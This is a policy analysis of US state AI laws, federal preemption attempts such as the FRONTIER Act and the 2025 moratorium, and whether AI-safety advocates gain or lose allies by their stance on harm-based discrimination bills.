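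The proposed ten-year moratorium, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, fits the first pattern because it covered almost every state law specific to AI. The executive order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), is harder to classify. It names only one state law, Colorado's, and claims that that law's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results". The signed order omits the leaked draft's complaint about SB 53 and its references to catastrophic risk and regulatory capture.

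The order reaches well beyond Colorado. Trump told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list had to include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs, which is his complaint about Colorado, and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose or report information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure and reporting requirements. Another section directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard is closer to the subject of a frontier law than to Colorado's notices to job applicants.

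Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, compared the draft order with the signed version. Charlie Bullock works on catastrophic risk at the Institute for Law & AI, so he has an interest in the fate of SB 53. He called a deletion from the draft a minor win for safety advocates, and lowered his estimate that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". He also noted that a president can't override state law by order. The order instead relies on lawsuits by a new Justice Department task force and threats to withhold federal broadband money, which smaller conservative states need more than California or New York does. A frontier bill in a conservative state is therefore more exposed to this pressure than SB 53.

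Nobody has shown why the White House removed the passage about SB 53, so we don't know whether more distance from Colorado would have helped. Child-safety advocates won a bigger concession than that deletion, because Trump excluded lawful state rules on child safety from preemption in the section that orders a proposal for Congress. Bullock attributes such concessions to the political clout of a cause that voters in both parties care about. That popularity seems to have won child-safety advocates their exception, and it is harder for a safety group to copy than a statement of neutrality.

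The administration's later actions were mostly in line with the complaint about Colorado. The Justice Department joined xAI in suing over the 2024 act, but Colorado replaced the act before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement saying federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law.

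In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override all three state frontier laws: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and an Illinois law that also requires outside audits. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

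The draft might have preempted harm-based laws as well. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that courts would probably apply the clause to any law that companies can obey only by changing how they develop a model. He thinks that reading would almost certainly preempt Texas's HB 149 and Colorado's replacement act. Others read the clause as covering only the three frontier laws. If Bullock is right, a clause about model development would have overridden laws written to prevent discrimination, which is the reverse of the usual worry about sweeping preemption.

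Obernolte and Trahan's next bill, the FRONTIER Act, removed much of the doubt. Introduced in July 2026, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve state rules on how people deploy and use AI. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the preemption clause as "aimed at closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples. The sponsors targeted those laws for their content, not as a side effect of targeting Colorado's, and left the harm-based laws in place.

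That choice needn't be hostile. The sponsors wanted to replace the state duties with stronger federal ones, including licensed outside evaluators and emergency powers to restrict a dangerous model. Bullock thinks directly trading state frontier laws for a solid federal system is a reasonable compromise, and that most of the safety community would accept it or stay neutral. Whether the trade is a good one depends on how good the federal duties are and how long states must refrain from regulating. A safety group's views on hiring software have no obvious bearing on either.

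After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Her new summary, dated 19 November, proposes a federal floor, which would let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The proposed protection for stricter frontier laws followed an election rather than a change in how safety advocates presented themselves.

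Many politicians who defend state authority would still leave catastrophic risk to the federal government. On 22 November, the National Governors Association proposed that the federal government oversee risks of national and international scope while states govern how people use AI (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, takes a similar view even though he wrote a frontier-style bill himself, which he withdrew earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce. He said at a panel that states should keep authority over matters like deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

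Frontier laws are exposed to preemption because a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border. That argument has little to do with harm-based bills like Colorado's, so advocates don't weaken it by distancing themselves from those bills. Distance could help only against a broad measure like the 2025 moratorium, and only if its sponsors were willing to exempt frontier laws once they understood how they differ from harm-based bills.

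### Legislators who are tired of AI bills

If the damage came from fatigue rather than confusion, a committee chair would understand the frontier bill but still tell its sponsor to wait, because the committee had already spent the session on AI. Fewer AI bills would pass after a busy year, and legislators would give the number of bills as a reason.

The totals show no sign of this so far. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that favours preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and 131 became law. In September 2026 Newsom signed a package of 13 AI bills. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have to do a lot more in the absence of federal leadership". Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that year even though the trade association had asked him to veto it. Lau and colleagues cite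 an exit poll from November 2026 in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Legislators who expect voters to care about AI have a reason to keep passing bills on it.

There is better evidence that one law can make politicians less willing to enact another on the same subject. When Newsom vetoed SB 7, a 2025 bill on software in employment decisions, he pointed to new rules from California's privacy agency and suggested waiting to see whether they worked. According to *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), he also vetoed a strict bill on children's chatbots that season, preferring a milder one he had signed. A frontier bill isn't a substitute for either kind of law, so it doesn't compete with them unless legislators regard all of AI as one subject.

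Legislators may be more prone to fatigue in Texas than in California because the Texas legislature considers bills only from January to June of odd-numbered years. A long fight over a harm-based bill could use up the committee time that a frontier bill needs, and the next chance would come two years later. Yet Texas legislators dropped HB 1709 and passed HB 149 within one session, so the fight over the first bill didn't exhaust them.

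A safety group can't do much about fatigue by taking a stance on a harm-based bill. Opposing one bill out of more than a thousand hardly reduces the legislature's workload, and a public fight over it takes up more time. The group has more influence over when its own bill is introduced. It can introduce the bill early, or wait for a session in which a harm-based bill isn't already filling the committee's calendar.

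### How California's governor treated both kinds of bill

In autumn 2025, Newsom had both SB 7 and SB 53 on his desk. SB 7, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required employers to notify workers and applicants before using automated systems in employment decisions and again after a decision, and to keep a list of those systems. It would also have barred employers from disciplining or firing anyone based on software alone. The Senate had passed it 28 to 9 and the Assembly 45 to 17, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

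Newsom vetoed SB 7 and signed SB 53. In the veto message, which HR Dive quoted, he complained of "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". Small businesses in Colorado made a similar objection. If annoyance with such paperwork had spread to frontier bills, it would probably have hurt SB 53, which also requires companies to produce documents. Newsom evidently saw a difference between requiring notices from every employer that uses scheduling software and requiring safety protocols from a few of the world's largest AI developers.

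The next year he signed a harm-based bill too. SB 947, a new No Robo Bosses Act approved on 30 September 2026, bars employers from disciplining or firing an employee based on an automated system alone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the decision against other information (National Law Review, *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, 2026). The law starts in July 2027. It is much narrower than SB 7, which covered almost all employment decisions, included independent contractors, and usually required notice before use (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026).

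Newsom followed the same pattern on frontier bills. He vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 after its author had narrowed it. On both subjects, he rejected a broad bill and accepted a narrower one a year later, which suggests that he judged each bill mainly by its own burden. This is good evidence against large damage from association with an unpopular bill, at least with this governor.

Newsom's treatment of SB 53 and SB 7 is limited evidence about legislators elsewhere. A governor with a large staff and weeks to decide can tell bills apart more easily than a part-time legislator can. Newsom also had a special reason to favour SB 53, because it drew on a report he had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. SB 7 was an employment bill with strong union support, not a copy of Colorado's act. AB 1018 was closer to Colorado's act and covered consequential decisions in several fields, but it stalled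 before reaching him.

### A reputation for restraint

A safety group can ask a sceptical legislator to support a frontier bill by saying it wants only a few duties for a few companies. If the group then endorses a bill that covers every employer with a hiring tool, the legislator may wonder whether the frontier bill is only the beginning. The group has the most control over this route to damage, because it chooses which bills to endorse. If an endorsement were causing such damage, people who had accepted the group's limited requests would mention it when they withdrew their support.

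The history of SB 53 shows that narrowing a bill can reduce opposition to it. According to Transformer's September 2025 article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, SB 53 dropped SB 1047's audits and its liability for catastrophic harm, and legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. Ball, a prominent opponent of SB 1047 who had since worked in the White House, put the chance of Newsom signing SB 53 at about 75%. After Newsom signed it, Ball described the bill as "really-not-very-harmful-and-actually-in-many-ways-good".

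A safety group could lose the tolerance of a critic like Ball, who accepts light rules for frontier developers but strongly opposes bills like HB 1709. If SB 53's supporters had campaigned for a Texas-style bill in California, he might have been more suspicious of SB 53. This is a reasonable guess, but it concerns only one commentator.

Encode's history complicates the worry about damage from association. The group grew out of the fight against algorithmic bail scores, yet its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was defending SB 53 in 2025. According to Transformer, companies complained in Senator Scott Wiener's office about needless paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Calvin said of the critics that "some of these folks are just never going to be happy", but none of the reported complaints concerned Encode's past.

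The Future of Privacy Forum left the legislators' working group to protect its reputation. It presents itself as a neutral convener, so being seen to take sides threatens its main work. A safety group, by contrast, is openly an advocate and needs legislators to believe its requests are limited, which they can check by reading its bill.

An advocacy group can lower the risk by endorsing only a bill's notice and review provisions, because critics then find it harder to claim that the group wants every proposed AI rule. Unlike silence, a partial endorsement also shows legislators where the group thinks regulation should stop.

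### Hostility toward safety advocates themselves

Each of the four routes assumes that the harm-based bill is the source of the trouble. Ball's 2025 piece in Hyperdimensional, *Turning a Blind Eye*, suggests otherwise. He argued that several of the AI bills Newsom signed that year were more burdensome than SB 53, yet hardly anyone in California's AI policy debate discussed them.

Ball's main example is AB 325, which restricts pricing software that uses competitors' data. The law carries up to three years in prison and civil penalties of up to $6 million per violation. It doesn't define words like "coerce", so Ball fears it could apply to a small hotel that uses software to set its rates based on those of nearby chains. Another example, AB 853, requires makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders to offer labels that show where a recording came from. Ball says technology libertarians ignored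 these bills because they were busy fighting "their perceived enemies: the AI safety community".

If he is right, some opponents decide which bills to attack by looking at who supports them. A safety group wouldn't satisfy them by avoiding harm-based bills, because they already object to the group. Two complaints that don't depend on Colorado fit this account. The leaked executive order attacked the idea of catastrophic risk and the motives of the people behind such laws, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in September 2025 that New York's RAISE Act burdens interstate commerce without providing much safety.

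Ball was describing only people who argue about AI policy in public, and business lobbies behaved differently. The California Chamber of Commerce's coalition fought SB 7, and in late August 2025 the Chamber began a wider campaign against overregulating AI. Employers and retailers had far more to fear from SB 7 than from SB 53, which didn't apply to them. Ball may also overstate how burdensome AB 325 is. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji of EPIC describe it as a ban on using shared pricing algorithms in a conspiracy or to coerce others, which wouldn't affect an ordinary hotel. Neither of Ball's examples is a bill against algorithmic discrimination.

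The estimate differs for the two groups of opponents. Commentators and investors who distrust safety advocates will probably oppose frontier bills whatever stance advocates take on hiring software. A chamber of commerce may have little interest in a bill that covers six companies, but if safety advocates endorse a bill that covers its members, it has a new reason to regard them as opponents. In a state where frontier developers have few employees and the chamber has many members in every district, the chamber's opposition could lose a frontier bill more votes than another hostile essay in a technology newsletter would.

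### Finding out what legislators think

A safety group can test these explanations before it takes a position on the harm-based bill by interviewing the staff of undecided legislators about the frontier bill alone. If they bring up impact assessments or "woke" AI unprompted, they are confusing the bills. If they say the committee has had enough of AI, the group should think about timing. If they call catastrophic risk speculative, the problem is the frontier bill's own purpose. The interviewer should mention the harm-based bill only after hearing these objections, and then ask whether the group's endorsement, statement of neutrality or public opposition would change the legislator's view of the frontier bill.

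Legislators who intend to vote no can give interviewers any respectable-sounding reason, so a survey experiment would give a firmer answer than interviews. Researchers could divide respondents at random into three groups and ask whether they support the same frontier bill. The first group would read only about that bill. The second would first read about a harm-based bill and its cost to small businesses. The third would read the same material as the second and also learn that one organisation supports both bills. Lower support in the second group than in the first would show that dislike of one rule carries over to another. A further drop in the third would measure the harm from the endorsement itself, which is the part a safety group can avoid. The respondents should be legislators or their staff where possible, since most voters have never heard of either bill and don't vote on them.

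## How to estimate what civil-rights, consumer and labour allies are worth

In the earlier state senate example, a frontier bill has 19 of the 21 votes it needs, and two more senators will vote for it unless its backers endorse an unpopular harm-based bill. If the safety group stays neutral on the harm-based bill, it gets to 21 as long as it keeps the 19. Suppose three of the 19 usually vote the way the state labour federation asks, and the federation badly wants the harm-based bill. If the federation drops the frontier bill because the safety group wouldn't endorse the harm-based one, the count falls to 18. If the federation complains but keeps lobbying for the frontier bill, it passes.

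The group therefore has to estimate how much its allies' support helps a frontier bill, and how likely they are to withdraw that support over the group's stance on a different bill.

### What allies have that safety groups lack

Unions and civil-rights groups endorse candidates, and a legislator who owes them a primary win will listen when they ask for a vote. They also have lobbyists in the state capital and members who will call legislators. And they can reassure Democrats that a frontier bill isn't a tech industry project. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported SB 1047, says socialists used to accuse people like him of being tech company stooges who played up the danger of AI to hype it. He thinks the fight over SB 1047 changed some minds. The socialist magazine Jacobin backed the bill without reservation in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*.

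Safety groups are short of people. About 200 came to the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in March 2026, which Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. Earlier protests drew closer to 25. In Howell Township, Michigan, which has around 8,000 residents, hundreds went to a planning meeting about a data centre, and more than a hundred spoke against it.

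Counting those hundreds as supporters of the safety group would be a mistake, because they came about water, electricity bills and the view. An ally's size sets an upper limit on what it could do for a frontier bill. To learn what allies actually do, a group has to look at fights they took part in.

### What the SB 1047 coalition did

SB 1047 had three sponsors. Alexander assumes that the Center for AI Safety provided the technical expertise, and Encode Justice brought young activists. The third, Economic Security California Action, is the state branch of the progressive group Economic Security Project Action. Alexander credits it with the idea for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and says "someone made some kind of deal" to combine its wish list with the safety advocates' in one bill. His sources were anonymous supporters of the bill, and he doesn't seem to know the terms of the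 deal.

If there was a deal, it was a good one for the safety advocates. CalCompute would have given researchers and startups low-cost computing. It would have cost the state money, but it imposed no duty on employers and didn't weaken the safety protocol. In return, the bill gained a sponsor with standing on the economic left. By the time of the veto, the group's director, Teri Olle, was making the safety advocates' argument as well as her own, saying that most voters "want their leaders to prioritize AI safety" (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*).

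The sponsors reported a longer list of endorsers, including the service employees' union SEIU, the food and commercial workers, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. They also reported that over 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September 2024 and that more than 7,000 signed a petition.

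SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union, was the best-known endorser. Alexander got the impression from its letter to the governor that the union was mainly worried about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, and would support almost any bill against AI. In a passage Alexander quotes, Ball wrote that Encode had recruited more than a hundred of the union's members late in the fight, and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. Alexander replies that a later open letter showed more specific interest in that risk. Ball's complaint hardly matters for counting votes, because an actor's call to the governor counts whatever the reason for it. It matters more for the next bill, because a union that joined over voice cloning may have no interest in a fight about outside audits.

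The bill passed the Assembly by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9, according to Alexander. It needed 41 of the Assembly's 80 votes and 21 of the Senate's 40, so it had eight to spare in each. The unions' support would have decided the outcome only if it accounted for at least nine votes in either house. That is possible in a legislature with large Democratic majorities, but the totals show only that the bill could have lost a minor ally and still passed.

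The public also supported the bill. Opponents had released a poll that described it in hostile terms, and supporters responded with one whose wording people on both sides had agreed on. In that second poll, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. The sponsors' publicity used a higher figure, 77%, but the jointly worded poll deserves more trust. Its result suggests that the coalition already had the public on its side and needed to make ignoring that support politically risky.

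It failed to do that with Newsom. Alexander blames wealthy donors. Ron Conway, an investor and close ally of the governor, gave $200,000 to fight the campaign to recall Newsom in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. Other Silicon Valley billionaires and Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Alexander shows that these people had access to Newsom, but not that their access decided the matter. Newsom's stated reason for the veto, that the bill regulated large models instead of risky uses, may have been sincere.

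Whether Newsom vetoed the bill because of a political debt to a donor or because he objected to its thresholds, the allies could do little at the last stage. Women's groups and actors couldn't undo the debt, and a petition wouldn't answer the objection. They also couldn't have rescued the bill after the veto, since an override takes two-thirds of each house and the Assembly vote was five short. Newsom didn't reliably support even the unions' own priorities, and a year later he vetoed SB 7, their bill on workplace software.

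The allies might have helped more if they had acted earlier. Wiener complained that the governor's office hadn't given its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. A union lobbyist who deals with that office every week has a better chance of hearing such an objection in June than a safety group that arrived in Sacramento the year before. When a safety group estimates an ally's value, it should give more weight to who in that organisation knows the governor's staff than to how many organisations signed the letter.

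### The fight over the federal moratorium in 2025

Privacy, civil-rights and child-safety groups again joined safety advocates, this time to oppose the proposed ten-year moratorium, which threatened both harm-based and safety-focused state laws. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, with support from White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios.

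The final vote of 99 to 1 makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove the clause, four Republicans had to join them. The outcome therefore depended on Republican senators, over whom progressive organisations have little influence.

State officials had more influence. Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy. MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill* reports that more than 260 state lawmakers signed a letter urging Congress to reject it. Some Republican senators thought their states had good AI laws, and others worried about internet grants, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). The Commerce Committee's text had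 tied the moratorium to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had the most influence on the outcome. She first agreed with the clause's author, Ted Cruz, on a compromise that would have cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the compromise "another giveaway to tech companies" (IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Within about a day Blackburn had dropped it and was leading the amendment to remove the clause. She said Congress couldn't block the states until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. By the time the Senate voted, at around 4:30 in the morning (EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State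 Law Moratorium*, 2025), the result was clear enough that Cruz voted against his own clause, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht credits the moratorium's defeat to popular opposition that reached the Senate through Blackburn and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. This reading suits his view that safety advocates should avoid mass politics, but the sequence of events supports it. He says the contribution of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development, "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Civil-rights and consumer groups probably did most to keep the Democrats united. In the Senate Commerce Committee Democrats' statement, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell's examples of laws worth saving were about robocalls, deepfakes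 and autonomous vehicles.

Every group in this coalition stood to lose something, so none had to earn the others' help. A safety group that had stayed neutral on Colorado's act, or even opposed it, had the same allies as one that had endorsed it.

Blackburn's abandoned compromise shows how such a coalition could split. If it had convincingly exempted child-safety laws, child-safety campaigners could have dropped their opposition and left the others to lose. Federal politicians have since moved towards narrower preemption, first with the child-safety exception in Trump's order and then with the FRONTIER Act, which targets only frontier laws. A civil-rights group has no laws of its own to defend against a bill like that. It would help only if it cared about catastrophic risk, objected to preemption on principle, or wanted to return a favour. Goodwill is therefore worth more to safety advocates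 now than in 2025, and the 99 to 1 vote is a poor guide to how much help they would get.

### What the allies complain about

People who work on discrimination complain that safety advocates' talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harms that are already happening, and that SB 1047 in particular overshadowed California's discrimination bill.

The discrimination bill was AB 2930, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have made developers send impact assessments to the state's Civil Rights Department and allowed fines of $25,000 per violation, according to CalMatters. In August 2024 a Senate committee narrowed it to employment, and Bauer-Kahan withdrew it. Alex Hanna of the nonprofit Distributed AI Research Institute told CalMatters that SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason". She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. Evelina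 Ayrapetyan, who had testified for AB 2930, made a similar complaint in *Time for California to Act on Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), the day after the veto of SB 1047. She pointed out that software was already deciding who got jobs, housing and credit while national attention was on a bill about hypothetical weapons.

They are right about the publicity, but SB 1047 is much less likely to have caused AB 2930 to fail. Nearly 100 companies from many industries opposed AB 2930, including the insurer Blue Shield of California, the dating app Bumble and the drug maker Pfizer, as well as the technology firms that fought both bills. An earlier California bill on automated decisions, AB 331, had also died. The legislature still had time for AI bills, since it sent the governor more than a dozen that summer. At most, the record suggests that a less crowded year might have given AB 2930's supporters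 more press coverage to counter those companies.

The broader complaint is that fear of catastrophe displaces concern about present harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this psychological claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third.

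Participants were assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions: one group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines and introductions were real news items that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times to keep the style uniform. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

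As expected, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a 1-to-5 scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though they should have fallen if the complaint were right. The 0.12-point rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing.

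One result supports the complaint. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale of 1 to 10. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi asked the question again in the third, larger study and found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which was indistinguishable from zero. A real effect of 0.42 points should have shown up there too, so the drop was probably due to chance.

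Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, which is a reason to doubt that warnings about catastrophe alone will win over voters.

The experiments are a limited answer to Hanna and Ayrapetyan because they test individuals, who can give high ratings to both discrimination and extinction. But a committee has a fixed number of hearing days, a foundation has a fixed budget, and a newspaper has one reporter on the subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, notes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Participants also read only a handful of headlines once, which is a poor substitute for several years of news coverage.

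A safety group can use this study to tell its allies that warnings about catastrophe don't seem to make the public care less about biased hiring, but not to claim that a frontier bill takes no time from a discrimination bill in the same committee. If an ally raises that problem, the group would do better to offer practical help, such as asking the sponsor to schedule the frontier bill's hearing so that it doesn't displace the other bill's.

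### The case that safety is the junior partner

After the veto of SB 1047, some supporters talked about a popular front with unions and other critics of AI. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, editor Shakeel Hashim doubts that this would help them. He calls safety "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and quotes Leicht, who says that environmental and labour groups "have bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies than catastrophic risks", so safety advocates will lose when their aims conflict with those of the other groups.

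Hashim's example is the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced on 25 March 2026. The bill would ban the construction of data centres until Congress passes laws that make AI "safe and effective", spread its economic gains and stop it from raising utility prices. It would also impose broad export controls to keep development from moving abroad. Hashim objects that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and doesn't say how the United States would reach an international treaty. Sanders spoke at length about existential risk when he announced the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Hashim wonders what will remain of the concern about existential risk when she takes over from Sanders as leader of the populist left.

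Others read the bill much as he does. The New Republic's *What Bernie and AOC Get Wrong About Data Centers* says it focuses heavily on redistribution, job losses and climate justice. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* says the bill had gained little support in Congress. However, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, later called for a national moratorium.

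There is also personal friction between safety advocates and the populist left. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". In a North Carolina primary in March 2026, a political fund led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger endorsed by Sanders. Wiener ran for Pelosi's seat in Congress against Ocasio-Cortez's former chief of staff. A safety group seeking an alliance with the populist left may already have opposed its candidates.

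The bill is weaker evidence than Hashim suggests. By his own account it was a messaging bill with almost no chance of becoming law, so its sponsors never had to choose between their aims, and we can't tell which they would have given up. It also came from politicians on the left, not from safety groups. With SB 1047, by contrast, safety advocates and their senator wrote the core of the bill, an economic group got one section, and the unions endorsed a text that dealt mainly with catastrophic risk. The junior-partner argument is convincing for omnibus bills that others draft, but it has little bearing on whether unions will help with a frontier bill that safety advocates draft.

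Labour is also divided. Construction union members build data centres, and Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers on opposite sides of the issue. In Minnesota, the building trades and the industry stopped new rules on data centres, according to KLFD's *Unions, industry halted new regulations on data centers*. The Iron Workers, one of the building trades unions, endorsed SB 1047. A safety group that joined the campaign against data centres to please some unions could lose the support of others that had backed its own bill.

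Leicht's fuller argument is about mass movements. He expects that a popular movement would settle on simple demands, while useful safety policy keeps changing with the technology, and that causes with more appeal, such as discrimination or the environment, would take over the movement. He also thinks politicians would discount genuine public concern if they learned that safety funders had organised it. A group could accept all of this and still seek allies for a single bill, for example by asking a union to endorse a whistleblower clause. Leicht himself recommends narrow organisations that speak for a particular constituency, and he names Encode, which has combined youth campaigning with support for laws against child sexual abuse material.

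### The case for a broader base

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* presents the best advocates of the opposite view. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, argues that safety advocates will never match the industry's money through persuasion unless they ally with constituencies that have power of their own. He says Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and the constituencies that take part will shape the result. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, thinks the movement has to take "side roads" through people's worries about their children and data centres.

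The best evidence offered by advocates of a broader base is a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. The poll suggests that safety has little influence among voters to lose, although Hashim and Leicht say it would lose influence inside a coalition. The advocates are less persuasive about what a coalition would achieve. The article concedes that no hard numbers show a more diverse movement would find it easier to pass AI regulation.

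In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute and its partners made the most ambitious attempt at such a coalition so far with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which they had drafted at workshops and ratified in New Orleans. Its 33 principles, grouped under five themes, include no legal personhood for AI, labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot, and criminal liability for executives in certain egregious cases (Hardin 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Bannon and Ralph Nader both endorsed the declaration.

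The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA, Public Citizen and Common Cause alongside PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign on extinction risk. These groups could sign without settling their differences over hiring software. But signing takes little effort and doesn't oblige the teachers' union, for example, to send a lobbyist to a hearing on incident reports. The accompanying survey of 1,004 likely voters, Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), is also little help in predicting whether allies would lobby. It found 83% agreement that humanity must remain in control of AI, a principle that few politicians would oppose and that no legislature can vote on as it stands.

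Several of the groups that do much of the work on harm-based bills, including Consumer Reports and TechEquity, aren't among the 42 organisations displayed on the list, and neither are any of the large traditional civil-rights organisations. The declaration is good evidence that unions, churches and parents' groups will publicly side with safety advocates, but poor evidence about the groups most likely to resent a neutral or hostile stance on a discrimination bill.

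The Pro-Human AI Coalition, formed later, lists more than 50 member organisations and a programme to coordinate policy at state and federal level. If its members start to lobby for each other's bills, their lobbying would be worth more than the signatures.

### Whether an ally would leave or only complain

On the public record, allies often complain but seldom leave. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity lobbied for AB 2930 and, after it failed, saw "gaping holes" in California's AI law, but she still called the passage of SB 1047 important progress. Ayrapetyan, then a research fellow at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, criticised the attention SB 1047 received. Eighteen months later, the center signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration alongside the Future of Life Institute.

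The clearest case of allies walking out had a different cause, the belief that industry was behind a coalition. In spring 2026, some child-safety groups quit the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition once they realised that OpenAI was funding it, as Hashim's newsletter reported. Shakir's remark about coziness comes from the same suspicion, as did the old charge that safety advocates were stooges. A group that stays neutral on a harm-based bill does little to raise this suspicion, but testifying against the bill alongside the chamber of commerce raises it considerably, especially if an AI company or its executives fund the group.

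Opposing the discrimination bill could take votes away from it, whereas staying neutral leaves the ally no worse off if the safety group never promised its support. An ally that loses its main bill of the year by two votes will remember that the group spoke against it.

Before announcing a stance, a safety group should look at how committed the ally is to the harm-based bill. A union that has made the bill its top priority, and tells legislators it will count the vote when it decides on endorsements, is more likely to retaliate than one that added its name to a coalition letter. Allies that want the bill changed or dislike it, as the Colorado AFL-CIO did in 2024, have little reason to treat neutrality as a betrayal. An ally is also less likely to leave if the frontier bill contains a section it wants for its own sake, as SB 1047 did for Economic Security California Action, because leaving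 would mean giving up that section.

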